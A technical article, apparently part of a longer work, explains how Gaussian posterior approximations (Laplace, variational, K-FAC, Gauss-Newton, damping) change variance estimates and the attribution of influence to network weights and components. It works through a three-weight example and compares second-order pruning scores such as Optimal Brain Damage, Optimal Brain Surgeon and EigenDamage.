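# How Gaussian posterior approximations affect attribution of influence to neural network components

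## What a Gaussian posterior says about the parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output using many numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training ends with a single setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the examples about as well. Bayesian statistics describes the range of possible settings with a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the weights given the training data and a prior. The prior is a distribution representing which weights were plausible before seeing the data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers often approximate it with a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, which a centre and a matrix specify completely.

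Researchers first wanted that matrix for error bars on predictions. It also appears, often without any mention of a posterior, in methods for choosing which weights to delete, tracing an output back to training examples, or measuring how an attention head (a unit of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text) responds to different data. These methods all attribute influence to a component, meaning a chosen group of weights such as a single weight, a layer or an attention head. Different Gaussians for the same network can give very different attributions, and a loss with only three weights shows why.

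### From a training loss to a Gaussian

Training minimises a loss. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, write it as a sum over the $n$ training examples plus a regulariser:

$$L(\theta) = r(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta).$$

For the usual losses, $\ell_i$ is the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output for example $i$. The regulariser is the negative log of the prior. Weight decay, $r(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^{-2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\gamma^2$. By Bayes' rule, $e^{-L(\theta)}$ is proportional to the posterior, so the trained weights $\theta^*$, which minimise $L$, are the posterior's mode.

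The Laplace approximation replaces $L$ near $\theta^*$ by its second-order Taylor expansion. The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so the linear term drops out:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta^*$. Exponentiating the negative of this expression gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$, precision $H$ and covariance $\Sigma = H^{-1}$. The precision measures how tightly the posterior constrains the weights, and the covariance measures how they vary together. The technique goes back to the eighteenth century, and David MacKay brought it to neural networks in the early 1990s. Part of its appeal is that it needs no change to training, so anyone with a trained network and its data can, in principle, compute $H$.

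The derivation needs a true minimum, but Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) note in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* that exact optima are hard to reach in practice. Immer (2020) points out in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* that the Hessian may not be positive definite at the weights that training does reach. It may then have no inverse, which is normal for singular models, where different weights can give the same function.

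Conventions about scale also matter here, because a slip costs a factor of $n$. Where Daxberger and colleagues sum the losses, Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, average them, as most training code does. If $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the mean loss, the posterior precision is

$$H = n\bar H + \gamma^{-2} I.$$

The data's contribution to the posterior precision grows in proportion to $n$, while the prior's stays constant. With plenty of data, variances therefore shrink roughly as $1/n$. Correlations between weights and the ranking of weights by variance hardly change as long as the prior term is small.

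A variational approximation uses the Gaussian $q$ closest to the posterior $p$ as a whole, usually found by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. Immer compares the optimality conditions for this method and the Laplace approximation. The Laplace precision is the Hessian at the mode, while the variational precision is the Hessian averaged over $q$. The two are equal when the loss is exactly quadratic. For a single weight with loss $w^4/4$, however, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the Laplace variance is infinite, whereas the variational variance is 0.58, not far from the true value of 0.68.

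### Freezing the other weights, or letting them adjust

Suppose now that the Gaussian is right, and ask how freely one component can vary. The answer depends on what the other weights do in the meantime. Let $C$ be the component and $U$ all other weights, and split the Hessian to match:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} H_{CC} & H_{CU} \\ H_{UC} & H_{UU} \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the weights in $U$ stay at their trained values, moving the component by $c$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12 c^\top H_{CC}\,c$. The component's conditional variance is then $H_{CC}^{-1}$, which is a matrix if the component has several weights.

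If the weights in $U$ may adjust, the cheapest adjustment to $c$ is $u = -H_{UU}^{-1}H_{UC}\,c$. Substituting it back lowers the cost to

$$\tfrac12\, c^\top\left(H_{CC} - H_{CU}H_{UU}^{-1}H_{UC}\right)c.$$

For a Gaussian, averaging over the other weights gives the same quadratic as minimising over them. The matrix in brackets, known as the Schur complement, is therefore the component's marginal precision. Its inverse is the marginal variance, which equals the $C$ block of the full inverse $H^{-1}$. Inverting the $C$ block of $H$ generally gives a different matrix.

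The Schur complement subtracts a term that is never negative, so the marginal variance is never smaller than the conditional variance. *Beyond prediction* (2015) uses this algebra to show that, for a single parameter, the two variances are equal only when the parameter has no posterior correlation with any other.

Here is the smallest case in which all this makes a visible difference. Measure three weights from their trained values, with a prior flat enough to ignore, and let the loss be

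$$L(w) = \tfrac12\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2\right) + 0.9\,w_1w_2.$$

Each weight has curvature 1, a coupling of 0.9 links weights 1 and 2, and weight 3 stands alone. The precision and covariance are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0\\ 0.9 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = H^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & -4.74 & 0\\ -4.74 & 5.26 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Weight 1 has conditional variance 1 and marginal variance $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.26$. Its correlation with weight 2 is $-0.9$, since an increase in one offsets most of a decrease in the other. Moving weight 1 by one unit raises the loss by 0.5 if weight 2 stays fixed, but by only 0.095 if weight 2 moves by $-0.9$. The loss has curvature 0.1 along the direction in which the two weights move oppositely and 1.9 along the direction in which they move together.

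Weight 3 has variance 1 under either definition. Conditional variances alone do not distinguish weight 1 from weight 3, although the data constrain weight 3 far more tightly.

The gap between the conditional and marginal variances depends on both the network and how it is divided into components. If weights 1 and 2 are treated as one component, no other weight is coupled to it, so its conditional and marginal covariances are identical.

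### Cheaper matrices and what they leave out

A full covariance matrix for a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about four terabytes in 32-bit precision. Nearly all practical work therefore simplifies the matrix, and the most drastic simplification keeps only its diagonal.

A diagonal Laplace approximation discards the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix and inverts what remains. On the three-weight loss, this gives weight 1 a variance of 1. *LR-GLM* (2019) shows that for two parameters with true variances $a$ and $c$ and covariance $b$, the diagonal approximation gives the first parameter a variance of $a - b^2/c$. With $a = c = 5.26$ and $b = -4.74$, this is again 1. That is the correct conditional variance, but it underestimates the marginal variance of 5.26, which is what readers would normally understand by the spread of a weight under a posterior.

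One might hope that fitting the Gaussian to the whole posterior would repair this. It does not, if the Gaussian is a factorised one, with no correlations between weights. *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2017) contains the short proof. For a Gaussian posterior with precision $H$ and a factorised $q$ with variances $\lambda_i$, the divergence is, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p) = \tfrac12\sum_i \left(H_{ii}\lambda_i - \log\lambda_i\right).$$

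Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda_i$ to zero gives $\lambda_i = 1/H_{ii}$, which does not depend on the off-diagonal entries of $H$. On the three-weight loss every $H_{ii}$ is 1, so every fitted variance is also 1. *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (2025) states the general result that the fit matches the precision but underestimates the variance.

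The direction of the divergence decides this. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) derives both cases for a linear regression posterior. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ instead gives each weight its true marginal variance, 5.26 for weight 1, but makes the distribution as a whole too wide, because it allows weights 1 and 2 to move in the same direction as freely as in opposite ones. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) points out that no factorised Gaussian can match both the marginal variances and the entropy (the overall spread) of a correlated target. On the three-weight loss, the entropy is 0.83 nats too low with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ and 0.83 nats too high with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$. In practice, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ is the usual choice because it needs averages only over $q$, which is easy to sample from.

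A block-diagonal approximation keeps the correlations within each layer or component and sets the correlations between different layers or components to zero. It reproduces the full covariance of the three-weight loss exactly if weights 1 and 2 belong to the same layer, but if they belong to different layers, it again gives weight 1 a variance of 1.

Even a single layer's block is often too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) reduces this to two million numbers by writing the block as the Kronecker product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. (A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.) One matrix holds the average products of pairs of the layer's inputs, and the other holds the average products of pairs of gradients at its outputs.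 For one example and a fully connected layer, this form is exact. Over many examples it is an approximation, because it replaces an average of products with a product of averages, as if the inputs and output gradients were statistically independent. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the eigenvectors of this product, which set the axes of the Gaussian, but replaces the eigenvalues with the mean squared gradient along each axis. This improves the Gaussian's widths along those axes but adds no correlations between layers.

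Two other approximations save computation by restricting the Gaussian to part of the space. The subnetwork version described by Daxberger and colleagues treats a subset of the weights as uncertain and freezes the rest at their trained values. By default, the software that accompanies their paper includes only the last layer. The variance of a last-layer weight is then conditional on every earlier layer, whatever matrix one uses for the last layer. Low-rank approximations keep the few directions in which the curvature is largest, and the variance in all other directions depends on damping.

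### Damping as a prior

Damping is a positive constant that practitioners add to the diagonal of a curvature matrix so that they can invert it. It may look like numerical housekeeping, but it has a statistical reading. In the library of Weber and colleagues, every covariance has the form

$$\Sigma = (\text{curvature} + \tau I)^{-1},$$

where $\tau$ is the precision of a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight. A damping constant enters the formula in the same place, so whoever adds one has in effect chosen a prior, and in any direction where the data supply no curvature, the variance is $1/\tau$ and comes from that choice alone.

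Converting damping into a prior precision depends on how the loss is scaled. If the Hessian is of the mean loss, the damping must be multiplied by the number of training examples, so a damping of 0.001 with 50,000 examples corresponds to a prior precision of 50, or a prior standard deviation of about 0.14 per weight. The prior's centre matters too, because a prior centred on zero would have pulled the weights towards zero during training, whereas damping added after training leaves them in place. Such damping makes sense only as a prior centred on the trained weights, which is odd because a prior is meant to describe beliefs held before seeing the data.

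Damping also narrows the gap between conditional and marginal variance. With $\tau = 0.1$ on the three-weight loss, the marginal variance of weight 1 falls from 5.26 to 2.75, while its conditional variance falls only from 1 to 0.91. With $\tau = 1$, the marginal variance is 0.63 and the conditional variance is 0.5. The gap narrows because the coupling between weights raises the marginal variance along the shallow valley, and damping changes the shallowest directions most.

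The following table gives the consequences of each choice for the three-weight loss.

| Gaussian | Variance of weight 1 | Variance of weight 3 | Correlation of weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 5.26 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Block-diagonal, weights 1 and 2 in one layer | 5.26 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Block-diagonal, weights 1 and 2 in different layers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal Laplace, or factorised fit by KL(q‖p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
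| Factorised fit by KL(p‖q) | 5.26 | 1 | 0 |
| Full covariance, damping 0.1 | 2.75 | 0.91 | −0.82 |
| Largest-curvature direction only, damping 0.1 | 5.25 | 10 | −0.90 |

In the last row, the low-rank matrix keeps only the high-curvature direction involving weights 1 and 2. It discards all other curvature, including that of weight 3. Weight 3 now has the largest variance of the three solely because of the damping constant, and the ranking by variance reverses.

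### The Gauss-Newton matrix

So far $H$ has been the true Hessian. Most software uses the Gauss-Newton matrix in its place. For one example, with network outputs $f_k$, the chain rule splits the Hessian of the loss into two parts:

$$\nabla^2 \ell = J^\top \Lambda J - \sum_k r_k \nabla^2 f_k.$$

$J$ contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, $\Lambda$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_k$ is the residual, the difference between the target and the network's prediction. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first part and drops the second. It never has negative eigenvalues and requires only first derivatives of the network. According to Daxberger and colleagues, it has become the default in Laplace approximations for deep networks, along with the Fisher information matrix, which equals it for common losses.

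Immer identifies two cases in which the Gauss-Newton approximation loses nothing: all residuals are zero, or the network is linear in its weights. Otherwise the part it drops can change some variances more than others. A toy network with two layers of one weight each shows this. Its output is $f = ab$ for an input of 1, and it is trained on a target of 1.2 with squared-error loss $\tfrac12(ab-1.2)^2$ and weight decay with precision 0.2. Training settles at $a = b = 1$ with a residual of 0.2. With the prior included, the diagonal entries are 1.2 in both the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton version, but the coupling between the two weights is 0.8 in the Hessian and 1.0 in the Gauss-Newton version. The conditional variance of $a$ is therefore 0.83 under both, while its marginal variance is 1.5 under the Hessian and 2.7 under the Gauss-Newton version.

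The pattern extends to larger networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass the input through. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is linear in the weights of any one layer. The dropped part then affects only the couplings between layers, which a block-diagonal approximation would discard anyway. But an attention head multiplies its query weights by its key weights, so the dropped part also affects couplings within the head.

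Immer also shows that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of a different network, one that replaces $f$ by its straight-line approximation around the trained weights. The resulting Gaussian is an approximate posterior for that linearised network. This may be why, as Daxberger and colleagues report, predictions can be poor when weights drawn from the Gaussian are used in the original network. Weber and colleagues found results consistent with this explanation when they fitted a small network to noisy samples of a sine curve. With a full curvature matrix and the same tuning method, the linearised network had a negative log-likelihood of 0.51 and the original network 3.44, where lower is better. This matters for attribution because a Gaussian may describe small changes to the weights well but large ones, such as deleting a head, poorly.

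The same test gives little reason to choose a covariance by its predictive score. On the linearised network, the diagonal matrix scored slightly better than the full one with one way of tuning the prior (0.77 against 0.85, where lower is better) but much worse with another (2.58 against 0.51). The best score under the second method, 0.45, came from a Gaussian over the last layer only, which gives every earlier layer a variance of zero. The test was a software demonstration on one easy curve, and Weber and colleagues do not offer it as a benchmark. Still, a Gaussian that assigns no uncertainty to most of the network can evidently predict well, so good predictions are weak evidence that a Gaussian's variances are right for any particular component.

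### Three meanings of influence

Which entries of the matrix matter depends on what one wants to know about a component, and "influence" can mean at least three things.

It can mean how much the loss rises when the component is removed by setting its weights to zero. The relevant variance is the conditional one if the rest of the network stays as it is after the removal, and the marginal one if the network trains further and compensates. Removal scores differ in which variance they use, and on the three-weight loss this choice changes the loss increase from moving weight 1 by more than a factor of five.

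It can also mean the share of a training example's effect that passes through the component. Giving an example slightly more weight in training shifts the trained weights, and an influence function predicts the shift by multiplying the example's gradient by the covariance and flipping the sign. If the gradient is 1 for weight 1 and zero for the other two, the full covariance predicts a shift of $-5.26$ in weight 1 and $+4.74$ in weight 2 per unit of extra weight on the example. The diagonal covariance predicts $-1$ in weight 1 and nothing in weight 2. If the two weights belong to different layers, the diagonal matrix therefore attributes the whole effect to one layer, while the full matrix attributes effects of almost equal size and opposite sign to both. This measure is separate from the effect of removing weight 1, since deleting a weight can raise the loss a lot even if the weight barely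 moves when a given example counts more.

Finally, it can mean the component's response to a change in the data, for instance when the training mix contains more computer code and less prose. This response is measured as a change in an average over the posterior, which can change even if the trained weights do not. In the three-weight case, upweighting every training example by 10 per cent leaves the minimum of the loss where it was, so an influence function for the weights themselves predicts no shift. But the posterior contracts, and the marginal variance of weight 1 drops from 5.26 to 4.78. Any measure that depends on the spread of a component's weights will therefore change.

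## Ranking weights for removal

Pruning deletes weights from a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation. An obvious way to rank weights for removal is by how much the loss rises when each one is deleted. Measuring that rise directly takes a separate evaluation of the network for every weight, which is too slow for millions of weights. Second derivatives of the loss give a faster estimate. They also define the Laplace approximation, so a pruning score built from them relies on a Gaussian posterior.

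### Two scores from one quadratic

Let $w$ be the trained weights and $\Delta$ a change to them. Near a minimum the loss rises by $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$. Removing weight $i$ requires $\Delta_i = -w_i$, but this does not determine the changes to the other weights.

In 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept the other weights where they were. The loss then rises by

$$D_i = \tfrac12 H_{ii}\,w_i^2.$$

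"Optimal Brain Damage" proposes a score to replace the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency", under which the smallest weights are removed first, and tests it on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Under this score, a small weight with high curvature can be more important to keep than a large weight with low curvature. The score uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, which is sufficient when a single weight is removed and all the others are held fixed.

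Babak Hassibi and David Stork objected to the diagonal assumption in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993). Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, lets the remaining weights adjust. It minimises $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ subject to $\Delta_i = -w_i$. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint shows that $\Delta$ must be a multiple of the $i$-th column of $H^{-1}$, and the constraint then fixes the multiple:

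$$\Delta = -\frac{w_i}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}\,H^{-1}e_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{w_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. With the first formula, the method removes a weight and adjusts the others to compensate in one step. Hassibi and Stork reported reductions of 90, 76 and 62 per cent in the number of weights relative to networks trained by backpropagation. In another account of the method, Hassibi (1993) reported that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem considered, and that this led Optimal Brain Damage to remove the wrong weights.

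The two scores have the same form. The conditional variance of weight $i$ is $1/H_{ii}$ and its marginal variance is $[H^{-1}]_{ii}$, so

$$D_i = \frac12\cdot\frac{w_i^2}{\text{conditional variance}}, \qquad S_i = \frac12\cdot\frac{w_i^2}{\text{marginal variance}}.$$

Each score is half a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared trained weight divided by its posterior variance. The first weights removed are those the fewest posterior standard deviations from zero. The Surgeon score never exceeds the Damage score because it uses the marginal variance, which is never smaller than the conditional variance used in the Damage score.

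### Removing one weight and removing two

Suppose the three-weight loss has its minimum where the weights equal 1, 1 and 0.6. The first two weights still have the coupling of 0.9 that gives each a marginal variance of 5.26.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained value | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Damage score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Surgeon score | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.18 |

Ranking by Damage scores removes weight 3 first, while ranking by Surgeon scores first removes weight 1 or weight 2, which tie. Both rankings are correct, because Damage scores give the increase in loss when the other weights are frozen, and Surgeon scores give the increase after they adjust.

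The trouble starts when someone removes two weights at once using scores computed for one. The two lowest Surgeon scores belong to weights 1 and 2 and add up to 0.19, but removing both raises the loss by

$$\tfrac12(1+1) + 0.9 = 1.9,$$

ten times as much. The low score of weight 1 assumes that weight 2 stays and compensates, while the low score of weight 2 assumes the same of weight 1. Recomputing the scores after each removal avoids this mistake. Once weight 1 has gone and weight 2 has risen from 1 to 1.9 to compensate, removing weight 2 costs 1.805, so weight 3 goes next and the total cost is only 0.275.

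Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *EigenDamage*, constructed a more extreme case with three weights, all equal to 1. Removing the single weight chosen by Surgeon increased the loss by 0.01, against 0.25 for Damage's choice. For removing two weights at once, Surgeon selected a strongly coupled pair with a predicted loss increase of 0.02 and an actual increase of 1.99, while Damage selected a pair with a predicted increase of 0.75 and an actual increase of 0.76. Their explanation is that using a list of single-weight scores to remove several weights together amounts to using a factorised Gaussian. The Damage list corresponds to the factorised fit by $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$, and the Surgeon list to the overly wide fit by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$.

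### Scoring a whole component

A component such as a layer or an attention head always involves many simultaneous removals. For a component $C$ with trained weights $w_C$, the two scores become

$$\tfrac12\,w_C^\top H_{CC}\,w_C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\,w_C^\top(\Sigma_{CC})^{-1}w_C,$$

where $\Sigma_{CC}$ is the component's block of the full covariance. The first gives the cost with the rest of the network frozen and the second gives the cost after the rest has adjusted. Both retain the couplings inside the component, which a sum of single-weight scores loses.

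If weights 1 and 2 form one component, both formulas give 1.9, whereas their Damage scores sum to 1.0. If the trained value of weight 2 is −1 instead of 1, the joint score drops to 0.1, but the Damage scores still sum to 1.0 and the Surgeon scores to 0.19. Adding scores can therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of removing a component, depending on the signs of its weights, and no constant factor can correct this.

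The frozen-network score can be computed without the whole block $H_{CC}$ by multiplying all the component's weights by a single number $z$, called a gate, which equals 1 in the trained network. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is exactly $w_C^\top H_{CC}w_C$, and the score is half of this. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) uses such gates on the outputs of a network's filters, the groups of weights that each compute one output channel of a convolutional layer.

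### EigenDamage: scoring directions

Couplings between weights make sums of scores inaccurate, so one remedy is to find coordinates without couplings. For the three-weight loss, a single rotation does this by replacing weights 1 and 2 with $s = (w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $d = (w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$. The curvature is 1.9 along $s$ and 0.1 along $d$, with no coupling between them. The trained values are $s = \sqrt2$ and $d = 0$, so the scores are 1.9 for $s$, zero for $d$ and 0.18 for weight 3. Damage and Surgeon now give the same scores, which add up correctly for any set of removals. Deleting $d$ does not change the loss, since it only forces weights 1 and 2 to remain equal, and one stored number can then serve for both.

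Nobody can diagonalise the full curvature matrix of a layer with a million weights, but K-FAC makes an approximate rotation affordable. EigenDamage, the method of Wang and colleagues, works as follows for a layer with weight matrix $W$:

1. Compute the K-FAC matrices $A$, from the layer's inputs, and $S$, from the gradients at its outputs.
2. Find their eigenvectors $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ and their eigenvalues $a_r$ and $s_c$.
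3. Rotate the weights to $W' = Q_A^\top W Q_S$. Each row of $W'$ now belongs to a direction in the layer's input, and each column to a direction in its output.
4. Give each entry the score $a_r s_c (W'_{rc})^2$, which is twice its Damage score in the new coordinates.
5. Add the scores in every row and column, delete the rows and columns with the lowest totals across the network, and train the pruned network further.

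If the K-FAC assumptions held exactly, the curvature matrix of the rotated layer would be diagonal, and adding the individual scores in step 5 would give the correct score for removing those weights together.

Wang and colleagues compared this with four methods that remove whole filters. Two add up single-weight scores within a filter. The other two use K-FAC versions of the component formulas above, so they account for correlations between weights within a filter. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after one pruning pass at a nominal ratio of 90 per cent and 150 more epochs (passes through the data) of training. Each entry gives the mean test accuracy over five runs, with the percentage of weights remaining in brackets. In the second column of results, the original training included an extra penalty that encourages sparsity.

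| Method | VGG19 | VGG19 with sparsity penalty | ResNet32 | PreResNet29 with sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 73.3 | 73.1 | 78.2 | 75.7 |
| Damage, summed | 58.1 (2.0) | 56.5 (2.0) | 59.5 (2.3) | 36.4 (1.4) |
| Surgeon, summed | 58.9 (2.4) | 44.2 (2.7) | 58.2 (8.0) | 32.8 (2.1) |
| Damage, per filter | 60.7 (2.4) | 57.6 (2.5) | 62.4 (3.6) | 34.3 (1.4) |
| Surgeon, per filter | 60.7 (2.5) | 57.6 (2.5) | 63.6 (6.4) | 33.5 (1.7) |
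| EigenDamage | 65.2 (2.7) | 64.9 (2.7) | 65.7 (4.8) | 65.1 (7.7) |

The VGG19 columns give the fairest comparison because all the methods kept similar numbers of weights. EigenDamage was 4.5 points ahead of the best alternative in the first column and about 7 points ahead in the second. It led by nearly 29 points on PreResNet29, but it also kept roughly four to six times as many weights as the other methods there. On the easier, ten-class CIFAR-10, it had no advantage on VGG19 at the same nominal ratio (92.3 per cent against 92.9 for per-filter Damage).

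The summed Surgeon scores did worst on VGG19 with the penalty, as the three-weight example suggested they might, trailing summed Damage by 12 points of accuracy. Keeping the correlations within each filter more than closed this gap. All these accuracies were measured after retraining, so they are only indirect evidence, but they agree with the algebra, which shows that better variances for single weights do not guarantee better scores for groups.

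EigenDamage has a drawback when the goal is attribution rather than compression. Each direction in the rotated layer mixes weights from many filters, so a high score no longer identifies an important filter. The rotation also works within one layer at a time, so it does not remove couplings between layers.

### Optimal Posterior Damage: adding the prior

Optimal Brain Damage traditionally uses the curvature of the loss alone. Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, replaced it with the full posterior precision, which includes the prior. Their score, Optimal Posterior Damage, is

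$$(H_{ii} + \delta_i)\,w_i^2,$$

where $H_{ii}$ now denotes the data's curvature only and $\delta_i$ is the prior precision of weight $i$. It omits the factor of one half, which has no effect on a ranking. The score uses the diagonal of the precision and therefore the conditional variance, although Dhahri and colleagues describe a diagonal Laplace approximation as modelling marginal variances.

With the same $\delta$ for every weight, the extra term $\delta w_i^2$ raises the scores of large weights more, which favours keeping them. For example, a weight of 0.5 with data curvature 4 scores 1 without the prior, and a weight of 1 with data curvature 0.5 scores 0.5, so the larger weight is removed first. With $\delta = 1$ the scores become 1.25 and 1.5, and the smaller weight is removed first. As $\delta$ grows, the ranking approaches one by magnitude alone, which rests on the assumption that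 Le Cun and colleagues set out to replace.

Weight decay nevertheless gives the extra term some justification, which does not extend to a damping constant added after training. Training with weight decay stops short of the minimum of the data loss, where the gradients of the data loss and the negative log prior cancel. Setting weight $i$ to zero then raises a quadratic data loss by $\tfrac12H_{ii}w_i^2 + \delta w_i^2$. Half of the Posterior Damage score is $\tfrac12H_{ii}w_i^2 + \tfrac12\delta w_i^2$, which is closer to this increase than the Damage score based on data curvature alone.

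Dhahri and colleagues went further and learned a separate $\delta_i$ for each weight during training. Their method, SpaM, chooses these precisions to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and it uses the Laplace approximation to estimate that quantity. This changes what the score measures. For a diagonal Gaussian with fixed curvature, the best $\delta_i$ satisfies

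$$w_i^2 = \frac{H_{ii}}{\delta_i\,(H_{ii}+\delta_i)},$$

and substituting this into the score leaves $H_{ii}/\delta_i$. At that optimum the ranking depends on how much precision the data contribute relative to the prior, so a learned prior need not favour large weights in the way that a fixed one does.

The following percentages are accuracies for residual networks on CIFAR-10 with no training after pruning. "Ordinary training" means training with a fixed prior.

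| Training and score | 80% of weights removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, magnitude | 88.2 | 32.9 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary, Posterior Damage | 88.1 | 37.5 | 17.3 |
| SpaM, magnitude | 91.6 | 81.8 | 41.8 |
| SpaM, Posterior Damage | 90.8 | 90.0 | 66.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from training with SpaM, not from the choice of removal score. At 95 per cent removal, SpaM adds 49 points to magnitude pruning, while switching from magnitude to Posterior Damage adds 8 points after SpaM and fewer than 5 after ordinary training. The comparison also included random removal and two gradient-based scores, SNIP and GraSP, but not Optimal Brain Damage, so we cannot tell from it how much the prior term contributes beyond the data curvature. Dhahri and colleagues also found that a diagonal approximation with one prior per weight consistently performed well, and that K-FAC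 was often only slightly better at lower sparsity.

### How far the quadratic can be trusted

Every score so far assumes that the loss remains quadratic all the way from the trained weight to zero. Molchanov and colleagues checked this for single filters by setting each one to zero and measuring the change in loss. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with gates after the batch normalisation layers, the Damage score had a rank correlation of 0.901 with the measured importance across all layers, not far above the 0.861 for weight magnitude. Adding the gradient raised the correlation to 0.957.

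Moving the gates before batch normalisation lowered the Damage correlation to 0.299. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard spread, so it largely cancels a small change in the gate. The correlation probably fell because the loss is almost flat near $z = 1$, and a second derivative there does not reflect the effect of setting $z = 0$, which removes the channel. Molchanov and colleagues also found negative entries on the Hessian's diagonal. Pruning by signed Damage scores removed the filters with negative entries first, and the network deteriorated despite the good correlation. They had computed that correlation after squaring the scores.

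Removing most of a network is a much larger step. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, removed 98.85 per cent of the weights from a small network trained on handwritten digits and 95.6 per cent from two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They recomputed the scores at each stage of pruning, and using more stages drastically reduced the damage. Damage pruning in a single stage without a limit on step size diverged for all five random seeds. Their limit on step size adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w_i^2$ to each score. This term has the same form as a prior with equal precision for every weight, and it also makes the method approach magnitude pruning as $\lambda$ grows.

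With 140 stages and the best $\lambda$, the loss rose as follows.

| Network | Magnitude | Damage | Gradient only | Gradient and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

After the first stage, the gradient matters because the network is no longer at the minimum that the Laplace approximation assumes. Once the score includes the gradient, the curvature adds little, and a score without second derivatives did nearly as well. Successful pruning is therefore weak evidence for a particular Gaussian approximation.

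Preserving the loss at pruning also did little to improve the final result. The rank correlation between the loss increase at pruning and the rise in validation error that remained after retraining was 0.67 for the small network but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for PreActResNet18. On the two larger networks, one epoch of retraining erased the difference in training loss between the best quadratic score and magnitude pruning. In principle, a Surgeon score is better suited to predicting the result of retraining because it lets the other weights adjust, but Laurent and colleagues left Surgeon methods for future work. Hundreds of epochs of retraining can also move the weights well outside the region where any quadratic approximation is accurate. Surgeon scores fail for a separate reason when two weights matter only through their product.

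These experiments all used image classifiers. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), which Dhahri and colleagues cite, has since applied second-order pruning to language models, using a Taylor expansion. The limits that Laurent and colleagues found on small networks give no reason to expect the quadratic approximation to hold over larger steps in language models.

### The probability that a connection belongs

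A removal score ranks connections but doesn't determine how many to keep. In *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning*, Sun, Song and Liang (2021) estimate each connection's inclusion probability, the posterior probability that it belongs in the network, and keep the connections for which this exceeds one half. Their prior for each weight is a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero. With a small probability $\lambda$, the weight comes from the wider one, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and otherwise from a very narrow one, with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The inclusion probability is the posterior probability that the weight came from the wider Gaussian.

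Computing it exactly requires an average over the posterior. The Laplace estimate replaces that average with the value at the trained weights, and the rule for keeping connection $i$ then becomes a threshold:

$$|w_i| > \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_0\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2}}\sqrt{\log\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\right)}.$$

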